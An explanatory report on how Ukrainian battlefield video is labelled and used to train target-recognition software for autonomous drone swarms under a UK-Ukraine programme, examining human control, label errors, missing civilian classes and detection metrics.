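# Battlefield training data for autonomous drone swarms: testing, human control and wrong targets

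## What these drones do, and the terms needed to discuss them

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves, so one operator directs the group rather than each aircraft. On 25 September 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence invited companies to build software for such swarms and train it on recordings from the war in Ukraine (*British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*). Up to 12 companies will work with Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian government platform that holds millions of labelled battlefield images. The ministry hopes that a few sailors, soldiers and aircrew could direct large numbers of drones at once, for jobs ranging from carrying supplies to hunting submarines and striking targets.

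Companies can bid in one or more of four areas:

- Target recognition: software that finds objects in sensor data, assigns them to classes such as tank or artillery piece, ranks them and follows them as they move.
- Distributed decision-making: several drones change their routes, priorities and behaviour as the battle changes, with no single point of control.
- Mission execution under constrained communications: drones keep coordinating when they can exchange very little.
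- Shared sensing: drones combine what their separate cameras and sensors pick up into one picture.

Ranking fits a little awkwardly in the first area, because putting a howitzer ahead of a lorry goes beyond recognising what an image shows and is already part of choosing what to attack. The ministry promises that swarms will reach decisions "always with appropriate human involvement", but does not define "appropriate" in its announcement.

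Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the agreement behind the competition in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The *Joint Declaration of Intent*, as the UK government published it, has three pillars: joint development of models, secure routes for data and computing power, and shared assurance, meaning checks that a system does what its makers intend. Companies will develop and test products against military problems that both governments have agreed on. Universities will study autonomy, cyber security and synthetic data. Pilot projects come first, and both sides promise safeguards on data, intellectual property and exports. The declaration contains no accuracy standard or rule on human control, and it creates no legally binding obligations.

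Britain is the first foreign partner to get this access. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists early projects that have little to do with swarms, including buried fibre-optic cables that act as sensors around military bases. Three days after the signing, a defence source told Rozouvan (*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, 2026) that Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification, which is much less than the September competition requires.

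Ukraine's own procedures and licences set firmer conditions. British companies must first pass Ukrainian export-control checks, and they can train models on the recordings but cannot access them directly or download them, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). Ukraine charges nothing for the data, but in return its armed forces receive licences for the software that companies develop with it. These licence agreements have no separate provisions on human rights, according to Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times. The Ukrainian government holds that the governments receiving access are responsible for complying with the Geneva Conventions and other treaties.

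### One mission, step by step

Suppose a unit sends six drones to look for artillery along a road behind the front, with one operator in charge. The mission has seven steps.

**Search.** The drones split the road between them and fly along it. If satellite navigation is unavailable, software can work out a drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored maps. UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets* reports that Ukrainian drones already do this.

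In **detection**, software marks the part of an image that contains something of interest. UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ* describes a winter wood of black trunks, shadows and patches of snow where a person may see nothing, while the software draws a red rectangle around a tiny human figure.

**Classification.** The marked object gets a class: artillery piece, tank, lorry, person. Detection and classification together make up target recognition.

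**Choice of target.** The next step is to decide which of the recognised objects to attack, if any. An operator can select one from the video, or software can follow a rule set before launch, such as to attack an object of a given class inside a given area. Letting software choose takes very little extra programming once it has a list of classified objects, but it is the largest change in the sequence for the law and for anyone near the road.

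**Approach.** One drone flies at the chosen object and keeps it in view, even if it moves. Software can do this alone.

**Attack.** The drone strikes. After this point nobody can call anything back.

**Assessment** means finding out whether the drone hit the artillery piece, and what else it hit. A drone that explodes on impact cannot do this, so another drone has to observe the result. Software could in principle compare pictures from before and after the strike, but the list of tasks that UNN reports from Ukraine's defence ministry includes navigation, recognition and strike, not assessment.

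Software can therefore take over every step up to the attack, and Ukrainian or Russian forces already use it somewhere for each step. The share of a mission that software covers is a poor guide to what a person still does. In *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*, Chomsky describes an interceptor whose developer has automated 95% of the cycle from launch to the destruction of an incoming attack drone. The operator still selects the target and gives the command to engage, so the remaining 5% includes the decision to use force.

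### Remote piloting, terminal guidance and autonomous target selection

Under remote piloting, a person steers the aircraft throughout. The common first-person-view drone works this way in its basic form. The pilot watches its camera feed and flies it into the target by hand.

Terminal guidance, which soldiers also call last-mile autonomy, is software that steers a drone to a target an operator has already chosen. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, described a trial of it in September 2026. (Brave1 is the Ukrainian state's defence innovation cluster.) Seven companies each had to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in up to three attempts earned a pass, and six of the seven passed. This standard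 is lenient, since a drone that hits only half the time would pass half the time. The ministry also described only one kind of target and no other traffic, so the trial measured whether a drone could hit a vehicle but not whether it could hit the right one.

With autonomous target selection, a person sets an area and a class of object, and the software picks the individual target. An autonomous weapon selects its target this way and then attacks without further human intervention. Hindustan Times notes in *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US military use almost the same definition. Ukraine's Hornet drone is a likely example. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and have AI direct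 them onto Russian military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). His account does not make clear whether an operator confirms each target before the strike. Investigators in Ukraine were more definite about a Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which had no radio link to an operator.

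| Step | Remote piloting | Terminal guidance | Autonomous target selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Person | Person | Software |
| Detection and classification | Person, sometimes with software marking objects | Person, sometimes with software marking objects | Software |
| Choice of target | Person | Person | Software, within a class and area that a person set |
| Approach | Person | Person, then software for the last stretch | Software |
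| Attack | Person | Software, on a target the person chose | Software |
| Assessment | Person | Person | Person, if another drone has a view |

Real systems do not always fit neatly into these columns. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, describes two of the most common uses for models trained on the Avengers data. In one, an operator acquires a target and the drone corrects its own course at the end of the flight. In the other, a drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". Yet when the ministry reported the September trial, it said that a human still makes the decision to strike. Both statements can be true if an operator approves the target that the drone has found, or if "decision" means the decision to launch. The published wording fits either of these very different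 arrangements. UNIAN's account, also based on The New York Times, is that most AI drones now in use need a pilot to confirm the target, while Russia and Ukraine have each used a small number that do not.

Hindustan Times notes that a drone with terminal guidance and one that selects its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer. Watching one fly would therefore not show which kind it is.

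### Why jamming moves software onto the drone

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to send video to the pilot and receive commands. According to Hindustan Times, jamming by both armies is so intense near the front that it stops many remotely piloted drones short of their targets.

Armies can keep the pilot connected or make the drone less dependent on the link. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that an enemy cannot jam. In 2025 it began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals, and it relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026. To depend less on the link, a drone can carry software that holds a target after the signal drops. A drone that sends and receives nothing also doesn't reveal where its operator is. The hardware is cheap.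 The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a target-locking module from $150, and says that it raises hit rates two to five times while adding 10% to 20% to the price of a drone. These are the seller's figures, but even a doubled hit rate would quickly recoup the module's price. Ukrainian intelligence has found consumer-grade Nvidia computers in several types of Russian drone and missile.

Outlook India (2026) stresses that resistance to jamming does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a drone can find its own way to a place and still wait there for a person to approve a target. But the approval has to travel over the link too. Terminal guidance is enough when jamming occurs only close to the target, since the operator can see and approve the target before the signal is lost. Jamming along the whole route is an argument for autonomous selection, because the signal is lost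 before any target comes into view and nobody can approve one. The drone then either gives up the attack or lets the software choose.

In its report on the September trial, Ukraine's defence ministry stated that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 50 strikes a month to 500, or from 10,000 to 100,000. Some of the increase reflects the growth of drone warfare overall. Hodunova (2026), in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*, reported the ministry's totals for all successful drone strikes: 105,800 in January and 200,218 in June, a factor of about 1.9. If the ministry counted both series in the same way, the share of strikes with AI guidance grew roughly fivefold. Unless total strikes jumped again after June, a tenfold rise is possible only if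 AI-guided strikes numbered about 20,000 or fewer in January, less than a fifth of that month's total.

The figure counts only successes, so it does not measure misses or strikes on wrong targets. It also does not separate terminal guidance from autonomous target selection. According to UNN, the ministry wants all Ukrainian drones at the front to carry such technology, so the figure will probably keep rising, whichever of the two accounts for it.

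### Three legal duties and two kinds of error

International humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, already applies to all these weapons. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires an attacker to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target again or calling off the attack.

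A correct label only partly meets them. The label "artillery piece" is correct for a gun beside an occupied house, but it contains no information about the house. A soldier who has just surrendered may look much the same on camera as he did a minute earlier. Outlook India notes that, with weapons that select their own targets, civilians may enter the area or a person's status may change between activation and strike.

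Labels can also be wrong in two ways. A false positive is an object that the software wrongly marks as a target. On the imagined road, this could be a farm vehicle with a long boom that the software marks as artillery. A false negative is a real target that it fails to mark, such as a howitzer under netting. UNIAN reports that developers judge a model by both counts before they load it into a weapon. Public figures tend to be less complete. For example, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that its own detection system finds 70% of enemy targets in drone video, which means that about three in ten are false negatives. The announcement did not include the number of false positives.

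A false negative leaves an enemy gun firing, which can kill soldiers and civilians within its range. The harm from a false positive depends on who chooses the target. If an operator chooses, the software marks the wrong object on a screen, such as a tractor, and the operator has some chance of noticing the mistake. If the software chooses, the drone may attack the tractor.

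## How combat recordings are turned into training data

Recognition software learns to identify howitzers from images in which people have already marked them. Developers call this marking annotation, and each mark is a label, usually a box around the object and the name of its class. If an annotator labels a tractor "artillery", the software is trained on that error and can mistake a tractor for artillery on a mission months later.

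### From the camera to a labelled frame

Most of Ukraine's training images come from video that drones record on combat or reconnaissance flights. The drones carry daylight cameras, thermal sensors (which form a picture from heat) or both. More than 9,000 of these drones are in the air, recording many terabytes a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*.

Many drones stream their video into DELTA, the Ukrainian military's system for sharing a live picture of the battlefield. Soldiers use it on phones, tablets and laptops, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) puts the number of users above 200,000. DELTA's live-video module runs Avengers, the defence ministry's own recognition software, which marks military vehicles in streams from drones and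 fixed cameras. *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, an older ministry release named after a deputy minister, describes this set-up. Danylo Tsvyok, head of the ministry's Defence AI Centre, said in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026) that the DELTA team also collects and structures the large datasets.

Between the raw video and a usable training image lie several steps, and Ukraine has published very little about most of them.

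| Step | What it involves | What Ukraine has published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Picking which frames of which flights to label | Only that new data has "practical value in combat conditions" |
| Removal of identifying details | Taking out whatever could give away a unit or a place | That it happens, but not which details go |
| Delay | Holding footage back until it is less useful to the enemy | That it happens, but not for how long |
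| Drawing of boxes | Marking where each object is | That millions of frames have annotations, but not who or what drew them |
| Choice of class | Naming each object | Examples of classes, but no full list |
| Quality check | Having a second person look, or measuring how often annotators agree | No method and no error rate |

Only a small fraction of combat footage becomes training data. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military, estimated that Ukraine had gathered about 2 million hours of battlefield video by late 2024, according to Macaulay (2026) in *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data*. At 25 frames a second, that is 180 billion still images. Ukraine's main training set contains about 5 million labelled images, or one for every 36,000 frames. Most of the other frames would add little, because neighbouring frames are almost identical, but the choice of frames determines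 what the software can learn. Picking frames that contain a target is quick, but it produces a collection with few pictures of farmyards, bus stops or empty woods, which the software needs to learn what to ignore.

The longer Ukraine holds footage back, the safer its units are, but the tanks in the footage also become more out of date. Russian crews keep adding cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, so a model trained on older footage may not recognise a tank, as Elena Davlikanova explained for the think tank CEPA.

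LB.ua reports that the delay and the removal of details are both meant to protect military personnel. Drone video often has coordinates, height and time printed over the picture, so it makes sense to delete them. But an outside reviewer would need those details to find out, for example, whether half the winter footage came from one valley.

It is not publicly known who draws the boxes for the ministry today. The fullest account of this kind of work comes from the first year of the full-scale war. *Data Annotation During The War* (Naminas, 2023), by the head of the Ukrainian annotation company Label Your Data, describes a project to find camouflaged equipment and soldiers in reconnaissance video. Five of the company's annotators worked on it for the first several months, and the company put in more than 2,000 hours in total. Later, one trained annotator stayed on as a verifier and supervised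 volunteers. For another project, on correcting artillery fire, the company trained volunteers from Lviv Polytechnic. This was a reasonable way to run an emergency effort, but it meant that people new to the job produced labels under the supervision of one experienced person.

Annotators also have to make judgements that a class list does not settle, such as how to label a burnt-out tank. The ministry illustrated its March 2026 announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners*, with a picture of four destroyed vehicles in a snowy field, each under a green targeting marker. If the labels do not separate wrecks from working vehicles, a drone that selects its own target may be wasted on a wreck and endanger anyone sheltering beside it.

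### Three collections of footage

The defence ministry lets outsiders train on these frames through Avengers AI Labs, the platform that British companies will use. Maksym Korzhenevsky, who led the group that created the original Avengers software in 2022, said in dev.ua's *We did something we never dreamed of in 2022* that the ministry owns the technology and that partners were willing to pay just for access to the data. The ministry used to be secretive about it and declined to give reporters any information in 2024, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. In March 2026 the government allowed companies to train on the data. By September more than 30 Ukrainian firms were doing so, and three of the resulting products were in use on the battlefield, LB.ua reported.

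Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts 5 million annotated frames in the collection, which would last less than two and a half days if played at 25 frames a second. The UK Ministry of Defence counts over 6 million detections of objects. A frame is one still image and a detection is one object found in an image, so a picture of three tanks and an infantryman counts as one frame and four detections. If both figures describe the same images, the average frame contains about 1.2 objects. But Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, lists the detections as sensor data in addition to the frames, in which case that average is meaningless.

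Neither count shows how many different tanks are in the data, because a drone circling one parked tank can produce thousands of frames and detections of it. The number of flights is a better guide to variety, since frames from one flight share the same weather and much the same ground. The ministry puts that number in the tens of thousands, which works out at between 50 and 500 labelled frames per flight.

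The Brave1 Dataroom is a separate platform that focuses on aerial targets. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to it, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. They use daylight and thermal recordings of these targets, mainly Shahed attack drones, to develop interceptors. The recordings cover different weather, times of day and sensors. Several Ukrainian ministries and military bodies built the Dataroom with Palantir, an American company. Ukrainian commanders also use Palantir's software to combine satellite, drone and other data, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Targets are easier to recognise against empty sky than in a village, where the surroundings help a model much less. A Shahed also has a fixed shape, and few civilian objects resemble it.

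The third collection belongs to Enabled Intelligence, a private labelling company in Virginia, which announced in June 2026 that it was adding more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to the library it offers for AI training. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026) reports that the labels cover aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground, and that the data is already available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, said that the footage includes every weather condition and terrain type. He did not disclose where it came from, so a buyer cannot easily tell which fronts and units it covers, or whether it overlaps with Avengers Labs. Ukraine's rules against downloading from Avengers Labs also do not restrict footage that reaches companies by another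 route.

### Training without seeing the data

Companies apply to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence to join Avengers Labs. The ministry checks a company's owners and managers for ties to Russia, checks for sanctions and confirms that the company does not operate in occupied territory. The criteria in the ministry's summary do not cover how well a company tests its software, but the ministry refers to a cabinet resolution for the full list.

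Once a company has access, it trains its model in an environment that Ukraine controls. In outline, its engineers send in a training program, the program runs on the labelled frames, and the trained model comes out while the frames stay inside. The ministry has not published the technical details, but models must be able to leave in some form, or there would be no products at the front.

Suppose a company's new model marks haystacks as armoured vehicles. An engineer would normally check the training pictures that contain haystacks, because an annotator may have mislabelled some of them, or every haystack may have a tank parked behind it. An engineer without direct access to the pictures cannot do this. The company can collect its own haystack pictures or ask the ministry's staff to look, but it cannot confirm the cause itself. It also cannot easily find out how many civilians are in the data,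 or whether near-identical frames from one flight are in both the training set and the test set, which would make the model look better than it is. Deliberately corrupted data would also be harder to notice.

Ukraine has good reasons for the restriction. "Walrus", a developer of drone software for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that the images could contain highly sensitive information about areas of operation, tactics and targeting. He also said that, in his experience, the quality of the data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model. If so, companies in Avengers Labs can improve their models but can't check the data and labels, which matter more. Ukraine could help them judge the data without releasing any images by publishing the number of labels by class, season and sensor, and how often two annotators agreed.

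CEPA adds that each company gets data tailored to its needs. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, gave the example of a firm building a Shahed interceptor, which needs thousands of examples of Shaheds from different angles but does not need tanks or trenches. That is sensible, but the firm also needs examples of birds, light aircraft and friendly drones so that its model can learn to distinguish them from Shaheds.

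*Z-FPV-v1*, an academic collection of annotated battlefield footage, shows small attack drones that wait on the ground in ambush. Its authors let approved researchers use the data itself and check the labels, provided they promise not to develop or improve targeting systems with it. Companies in Avengers Labs, by contrast, may build weapons but cannot check the labels on the data they use.

### What the footage leaves out

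Commanders send drones where they expect the enemy, so most of the people filmed near the front line are soldiers and most of the vehicles are military. The footage includes few civilian scenes, such as a school bus or a man repairing a roof. A model trained on it may still work well near the trenches, but it is less reliable further back, where soldiers are a small minority of the people in view.

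The training data also depends on which units share their footage. Data is often scattered across units and databases, according to Euromaidan Press. An interviewer for LB.ua told Tsvyok that soldiers sometimes hold data back because they are unsure whether they may share it. He answered that nobody acting within their duties and access rights needs to worry. Units that are well connected and confident of the rules probably supply a disproportionate share of the footage. If they also have better cameras, the software is trained on clearer images than it will get from many other units.

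Missing footage from lost flights is harder to replace. A remotely piloted drone sends video until its link fails, so the pilot's recording stops when jamming succeeds. If the drone flies on alone and then explodes, anything it recorded after losing the link is destroyed. Britain wants swarms that keep working when communications are poor, but those conditions yield the least footage. A second drone sometimes films the scene from above, but from a different angle and height.

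In many frames a person is only a few pixels high, and nobody can tell a rifle from a spade. Annotators who know that the drone attacked an object may assume it was a target. Ukraine has not said whether annotators see the end of the flight or the unit's report on it. If they do, a pilot who mistakes a civilian van for an army one can lead the annotator to label it wrongly, and the software then learns from that label.

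### Whether civilians have a label

The published examples of classes are tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shaheds and reconnaissance drones. They do not include civilians, medics, surrendering soldiers or civilian vehicles. Ukraine's ministry describes its list as a range of targets, so it may have left out non-target classes. Enabled Intelligence's "ground activity" could include almost anything. No public source shows whether any of these collections labels protected people or vehicles, or how many such examples it has.

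Detection software is usually trained to treat everything outside the labelled boxes in a frame as background. Suppose a frame shows two soldiers with boxes and a farmer without one. Training on that frame makes the software slightly more likely to ignore figures like the farmer. This helps if he looks different from the soldiers, but gives the software conflicting examples if he looks like them. If farmers rarely appear in the data, the software gets almost no such training. In either case, a model whose only class for a human being is "infantry" cannot output "civilian". It can only give the farmer a low score for "infantry", and if the score is not low enough, he is shown on the screen as a target.

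A civilian class would help with vehicles, since a bus and a tank have different shapes, but much less with people. A medic may wear the same uniform as the rest of the unit, and a painted red cross shows poorly or not at all on a thermal image. A person surrenders over several seconds, for example by dropping a weapon and raising both hands, so annotators would have to label stretches of video rather than single frames. It is also hard to tell which side a tank belongs to, because both armies drive the same Soviet designs. LB.ua lists "Russian tanks" where the ministry's English text has only "tanks".

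Tsvyok told LB.ua that the possible presence of civilians is a reason to have a human make the final decision. It is unclear from this statement whether the software warns operators that a figure might be a civilian.

### How one wrong label spreads

For example, a training set might contain 100 thermal pictures, taken at night, of farm vehicles like the one with a long boom on the imagined road. Annotators, seeing a warm engine and a long thin shape, might label 60 of them "artillery" and the other 40 correctly.

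During training, the software gives each picture a score *p* between 0 and 1 for "artillery", and the training program adjusts it to fit the labels as closely as possible. If the 100 pictures look alike, one score has to serve for all of them. A standard measure of the misfit is

−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*),

and this is smallest when *p* = 0.6. Now suppose the developer sets the software to mark anything above 0.5. It will mark every one of these farm vehicles as artillery. The annotators were wrong about 60% of them, and the software is wrong about all of them.

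If the annotators had mislabelled only 20 of the 100, the score would have settled at 0.2 and the software would have marked none. A real model's scores would not match the share of wrong labels so exactly, because it also picks up small differences between pictures and learns from images of actual howitzers. But the example shows why the total number of label errors is a poor measure of the danger. Sixty mistakes about the same kind of object can do more harm than thousands of careless mistakes spread over every kind.

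Developers disagree about the relative importance of label quality and the amount of data. Walrus put label quality first, whereas Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, credited his system's performance partly to volume and told Euromaidan Press that it had trained on millions of videos. More data reduces the effect of random labeling mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake that annotators keep making, because the extra images have the same wrong label.

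An ordinary quality check would probably miss the problem. Sixty bad labels among 5 million frames is about one in 83,000, so an inspector who examines 1,000 frames at random has a 99% chance of seeing none of them. Testing the finished model can mislead as well. If the same annotators labelled the test pictures, about 60 in every 100 farm vehicles are labelled "artillery" there too, and the model scores as correct each time it repeats the error. To catch the error, someone has to search for farm vehicles specifically and confirm what they were from a source other than the picture.

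### Labels drawn by software

People cannot label everything by hand. According to Naminas, four of Label Your Data's annotators spent about two months labelling 700 hours of sound recordings for Zvook, a system that detects missiles by sound. At that pace, they would need about 120 years to label Enabled Intelligence's 500,000 hours of footage, and drawing boxes on video is slower than marking sounds. Enabled Intelligence could have used hundreds of annotators or labelled only a sample of frames, but it is more likely that software drew many of the boxes. DefenseScoop reports that the footage comes "pre-labeled" and validated, but does not explain how this is done.

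Ukraine could do the same. Its detection software already examines more than 100,000 video streams a month, and each box it draws could become a label once a person approves it. The British figure of 6 million "detections" may even include such boxes, because engineers often use that word for what software finds. Neither government has said whether its data includes boxes drawn by software.

Checking a suggested box is much faster than drawing one, and a model can spot things that a tired annotator overlooks. But the annotator may also overlook targets that the model doesn't suggest. For example, if there are 1,000 real targets and the model finds 70% of them, the rate that Ukraine's ministry claims for its own system, it suggests 700 boxes. If the annotator approves them all and notices 100 of the 300 missing targets, the other 200 go into the next round of training as background, and the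 new model learns to ignore them. If the test data has the same gaps, a new model that finds only the 800 labelled targets gets a perfect score, although it has missed one in five real targets.

Annotators may accept wrong labels suggested by software because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Software can also follow an object through a video and copy its label from frame to frame. If a person approves a wrong label at the start of a ten-second clip recorded at 25 frames per second, the software copies the error to all 250 frames. Having a second person label a sample without seeing the suggestions would show how often annotators accept wrong ones.

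### People who never agreed to be filmed

Much of this footage shows drones hunting people. The shared videos include attacks on soldiers and their attempts to escape, such as a man jumping aside or a driver swerving, according to the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. This is part of the footage's value to developers. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) notes that foreign companies want the data to teach models how people, as well as machines, behave. Ukrainian drones recorded about 820,000 strikes in 2025, roughly 240,000 of which killed or critically wounded people, Macaulay reports. There is no public figure for how many of those deaths are in the training sets.

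The recordings also show civilians. Naminas recalls that in March and April 2022 her annotators labelled footage from occupied Bucha and Irpin, their home towns. She says it was hard for them to watch the destruction and treat it as work.

Nobody can ask a soldier for consent in the middle of an attack, and armies have always studied pictures of their enemies, so reuse of the data is a more practical question than consent. Kant told DefenseScoop that his company's footage could also serve commercial purposes such as item delivery. The buried-cable sensors for British military bases, which probably do not rely on drone video, use Ukrainian data to protect the bases from "protestors and hostile actors". In August 2026 a British defence site was about to receive the first of these sensors, which would mean using wartime data to watch protesters in a country at peace. The UK Prime Minister's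 Office suggests that prisons, railways and airports could have the sensors later.

Macaulay notes concerns that private firms might handle the footage unsafely. Keeping it on Ukrainian servers protects it against leaks but does not limit what a company does with a model after training. The joint declaration that the UK government published promises to respect each country's sovereignty over its data but does not mention the people in the footage.

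## How a recognition model is trained and what its scores mean

Ukraine has not published the design of Avengers or of the models that companies train in Avengers Labs. But nearly all published detectors learn in much the same way, and the ministry's engineers draw on the research behind them in their own papers, so that research is a reasonable guide to how the labelled frames are used.

### From an image to a list of boxes

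A detector is a mathematical function that takes an image, as a grid of numbers, and returns a list of boxes. Each box has coordinates, a class from a fixed list and a score between 0 and 1. The output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means finding weights that make the detector's boxes match the annotators' boxes. According to Digital State, people drew the boxes for Avengers by hand.

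*Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), by researchers at the company Sherpa.ai, sets out the usual procedure and applies it to military drone images. The training program runs the detector on a small batch of images and adds up its errors in a single number, the loss:

loss = classification error + λ × location error

The classification error grows as the class scores depart from the labels, and the location error grows as the boxes drift from where the annotators put them. The developer chooses λ to set how much location counts. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces it:

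new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the list of those calculated effects, and η sets the size of the step. Sherpa.ai's researchers used batches of 16 images and went through their training set 100 times. They tested the trained detector on images kept out of training, because a detector can do well on images it has learned from but badly on new ones.

A trained detector still outputs many boxes that contain nothing of interest, most of them with scores near zero. The developer sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and the software keeps only the boxes that score higher. Raising the threshold removes false positives but also loses some real targets. The threshold can be lower when an analyst checks every box on a screen than when a drone selects its own target.

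### Counting hits and mistakes

To score a detector, researchers have to decide when a box counts as correct. They use intersection over union (IoU), which compares the software's box with the annotator's:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that they cover

A box usually counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU is above 0.5. For distant objects, a single pixel can change the result. If the software's box and the label are both 10 pixels square and are offset sideways by three pixels, the IoU is 70/130, or 0.54, and the box counts as correct. An offset of four pixels lowers the IoU to 60/140, or 0.43, which is too low. With boxes 100 pixels square, the same four-pixel offset leaves an IoU of 0.92. Annotators can easily differ by this much. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) compares collections of thermal images of drones and finds that some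 have boxes drawn tightly around the body, while others include the arms and blurred propellers.

Two measures follow from the count of correct and incorrect boxes:

recall = targets found ÷ all real targets

precision = targets found ÷ all objects marked

Suppose there are 100 real targets in a set of test images. The software finds 70 of them and wrongly marks 30 other objects. Recall is 70/100 and precision is 70/(70 + 30), so both are 70%. They are equal only because the 30 missed targets happen to match the 30 wrong marks. With another threshold, the same model might give the results in the first or last row of this invented example:

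| Threshold | Real targets found, of 100 | Other objects marked | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 50% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 85 | 170 | 85% | 33% |

Average precision (AP) combines all the thresholds in one number. The researcher ranks the boxes by score, goes down the list and notes the precision each time recall rises:

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

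Here Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at step *n*. Suppose there are four real targets and the software finds three of them, with ranked boxes that are right, right, wrong, right. Recall rises by 0.25 at each correct box, where precision is 1, 1 and 0.75, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69. Averaging AP over all classes gives mean average precision (mAP). A stricter version also averages over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95.

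AP is useful for comparing models, but a drone's detector runs at one threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work by Oksuz and colleagues, who argue that developers should therefore judge a detector at the threshold it will use.

The false-positive rate is a separate measure. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition in radar images, defines it as the number of non-targets wrongly marked as targets divided by the total number of non-targets. The 30 wrong marks above would give a rate of 10% if the software had examined 300 non-targets, and 0.1% if it had examined 30,000. Most detection benchmarks can't be used to calculate this rate because nobody has counted the non-targets, such as haystacks and tractors, in their images.

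Benchmarks also count very different mistakes as false positives. If the software labels a tank "artillery", the usual rules count a false positive for artillery and a miss for tanks, although both are military targets. If it labels a civilian tractor "artillery", that also counts as one false positive.

### Two tests on military drone images

In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of 1,700 drone images with just over 4,100 labels in seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. They made four altered versions of the collection: greyscale, simulated thermal, simulated night vision, and mild blur and fog. They trained and tested a small detector separately on each. Precision ranged from 62% to 75% and recall from 56% to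 67%.

The four versions are a weak test of bad conditions. The "thermal" images are daylight photographs that the researchers recoloured by brightness, so a white van in the sun looks hot and a running engine under a dark cover looks cold. The "night" images are brightened, green-tinted greyscale pictures. They add no information to the greyscale version, yet their mAP was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for greyscale. The blurred version had the lowest precision and recall but the second-highest mAP. Such results can occur together, but they are odd enough that the ranking of the four versions deserves little weight.

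Sherpa.ai's researchers used the same collection in its original colours and repeated each experiment ten times. Their best model reached an mAP of 0.73, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 between runs. It did best on rocket launchers (0.84) and tanks (0.83), and worst on soldiers (0.61). Under the stricter version of the measure, the score for soldiers fell to 0.34. This is unsurprising, because people are small and change shape as they move. But the average over all classes therefore overstates how well the model detects soldiers, the class where mistakes are most likely to kill a civilian.

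The experiment mainly tested whether drones could learn from one another without sharing images. The researchers divided the training images among four simulated drones. Models trained on one drone's images scored 0.47 on average. When the drones exchanged weights, the joint model scored 0.71, nearly as high as the model trained on all the images together. An army could use this method to train models on footage that its units may not hand over.

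Neither study tested whether software can distinguish military objects from civilian ones, since the collection has no civilian classes. VisDrone, the most common benchmark for drone images, has no military classes. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) describes it as containing about 471,000 labelled objects from 14 Chinese cities, in ten classes such as pedestrian, van, bus and truck. A high score on either benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model can distinguish a military truck from a civilian one.

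### What a small model gives up

A drone has limited power and space for a computer, so it usually carries a small model. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* lists the sizes of models in YOLOv8, a common family of detectors. The smallest has 3.2 million weights and needs 8.7 billion calculations per image. The largest listed has 43.7 million weights and needs 165 billion calculations per image, 19 times as many.

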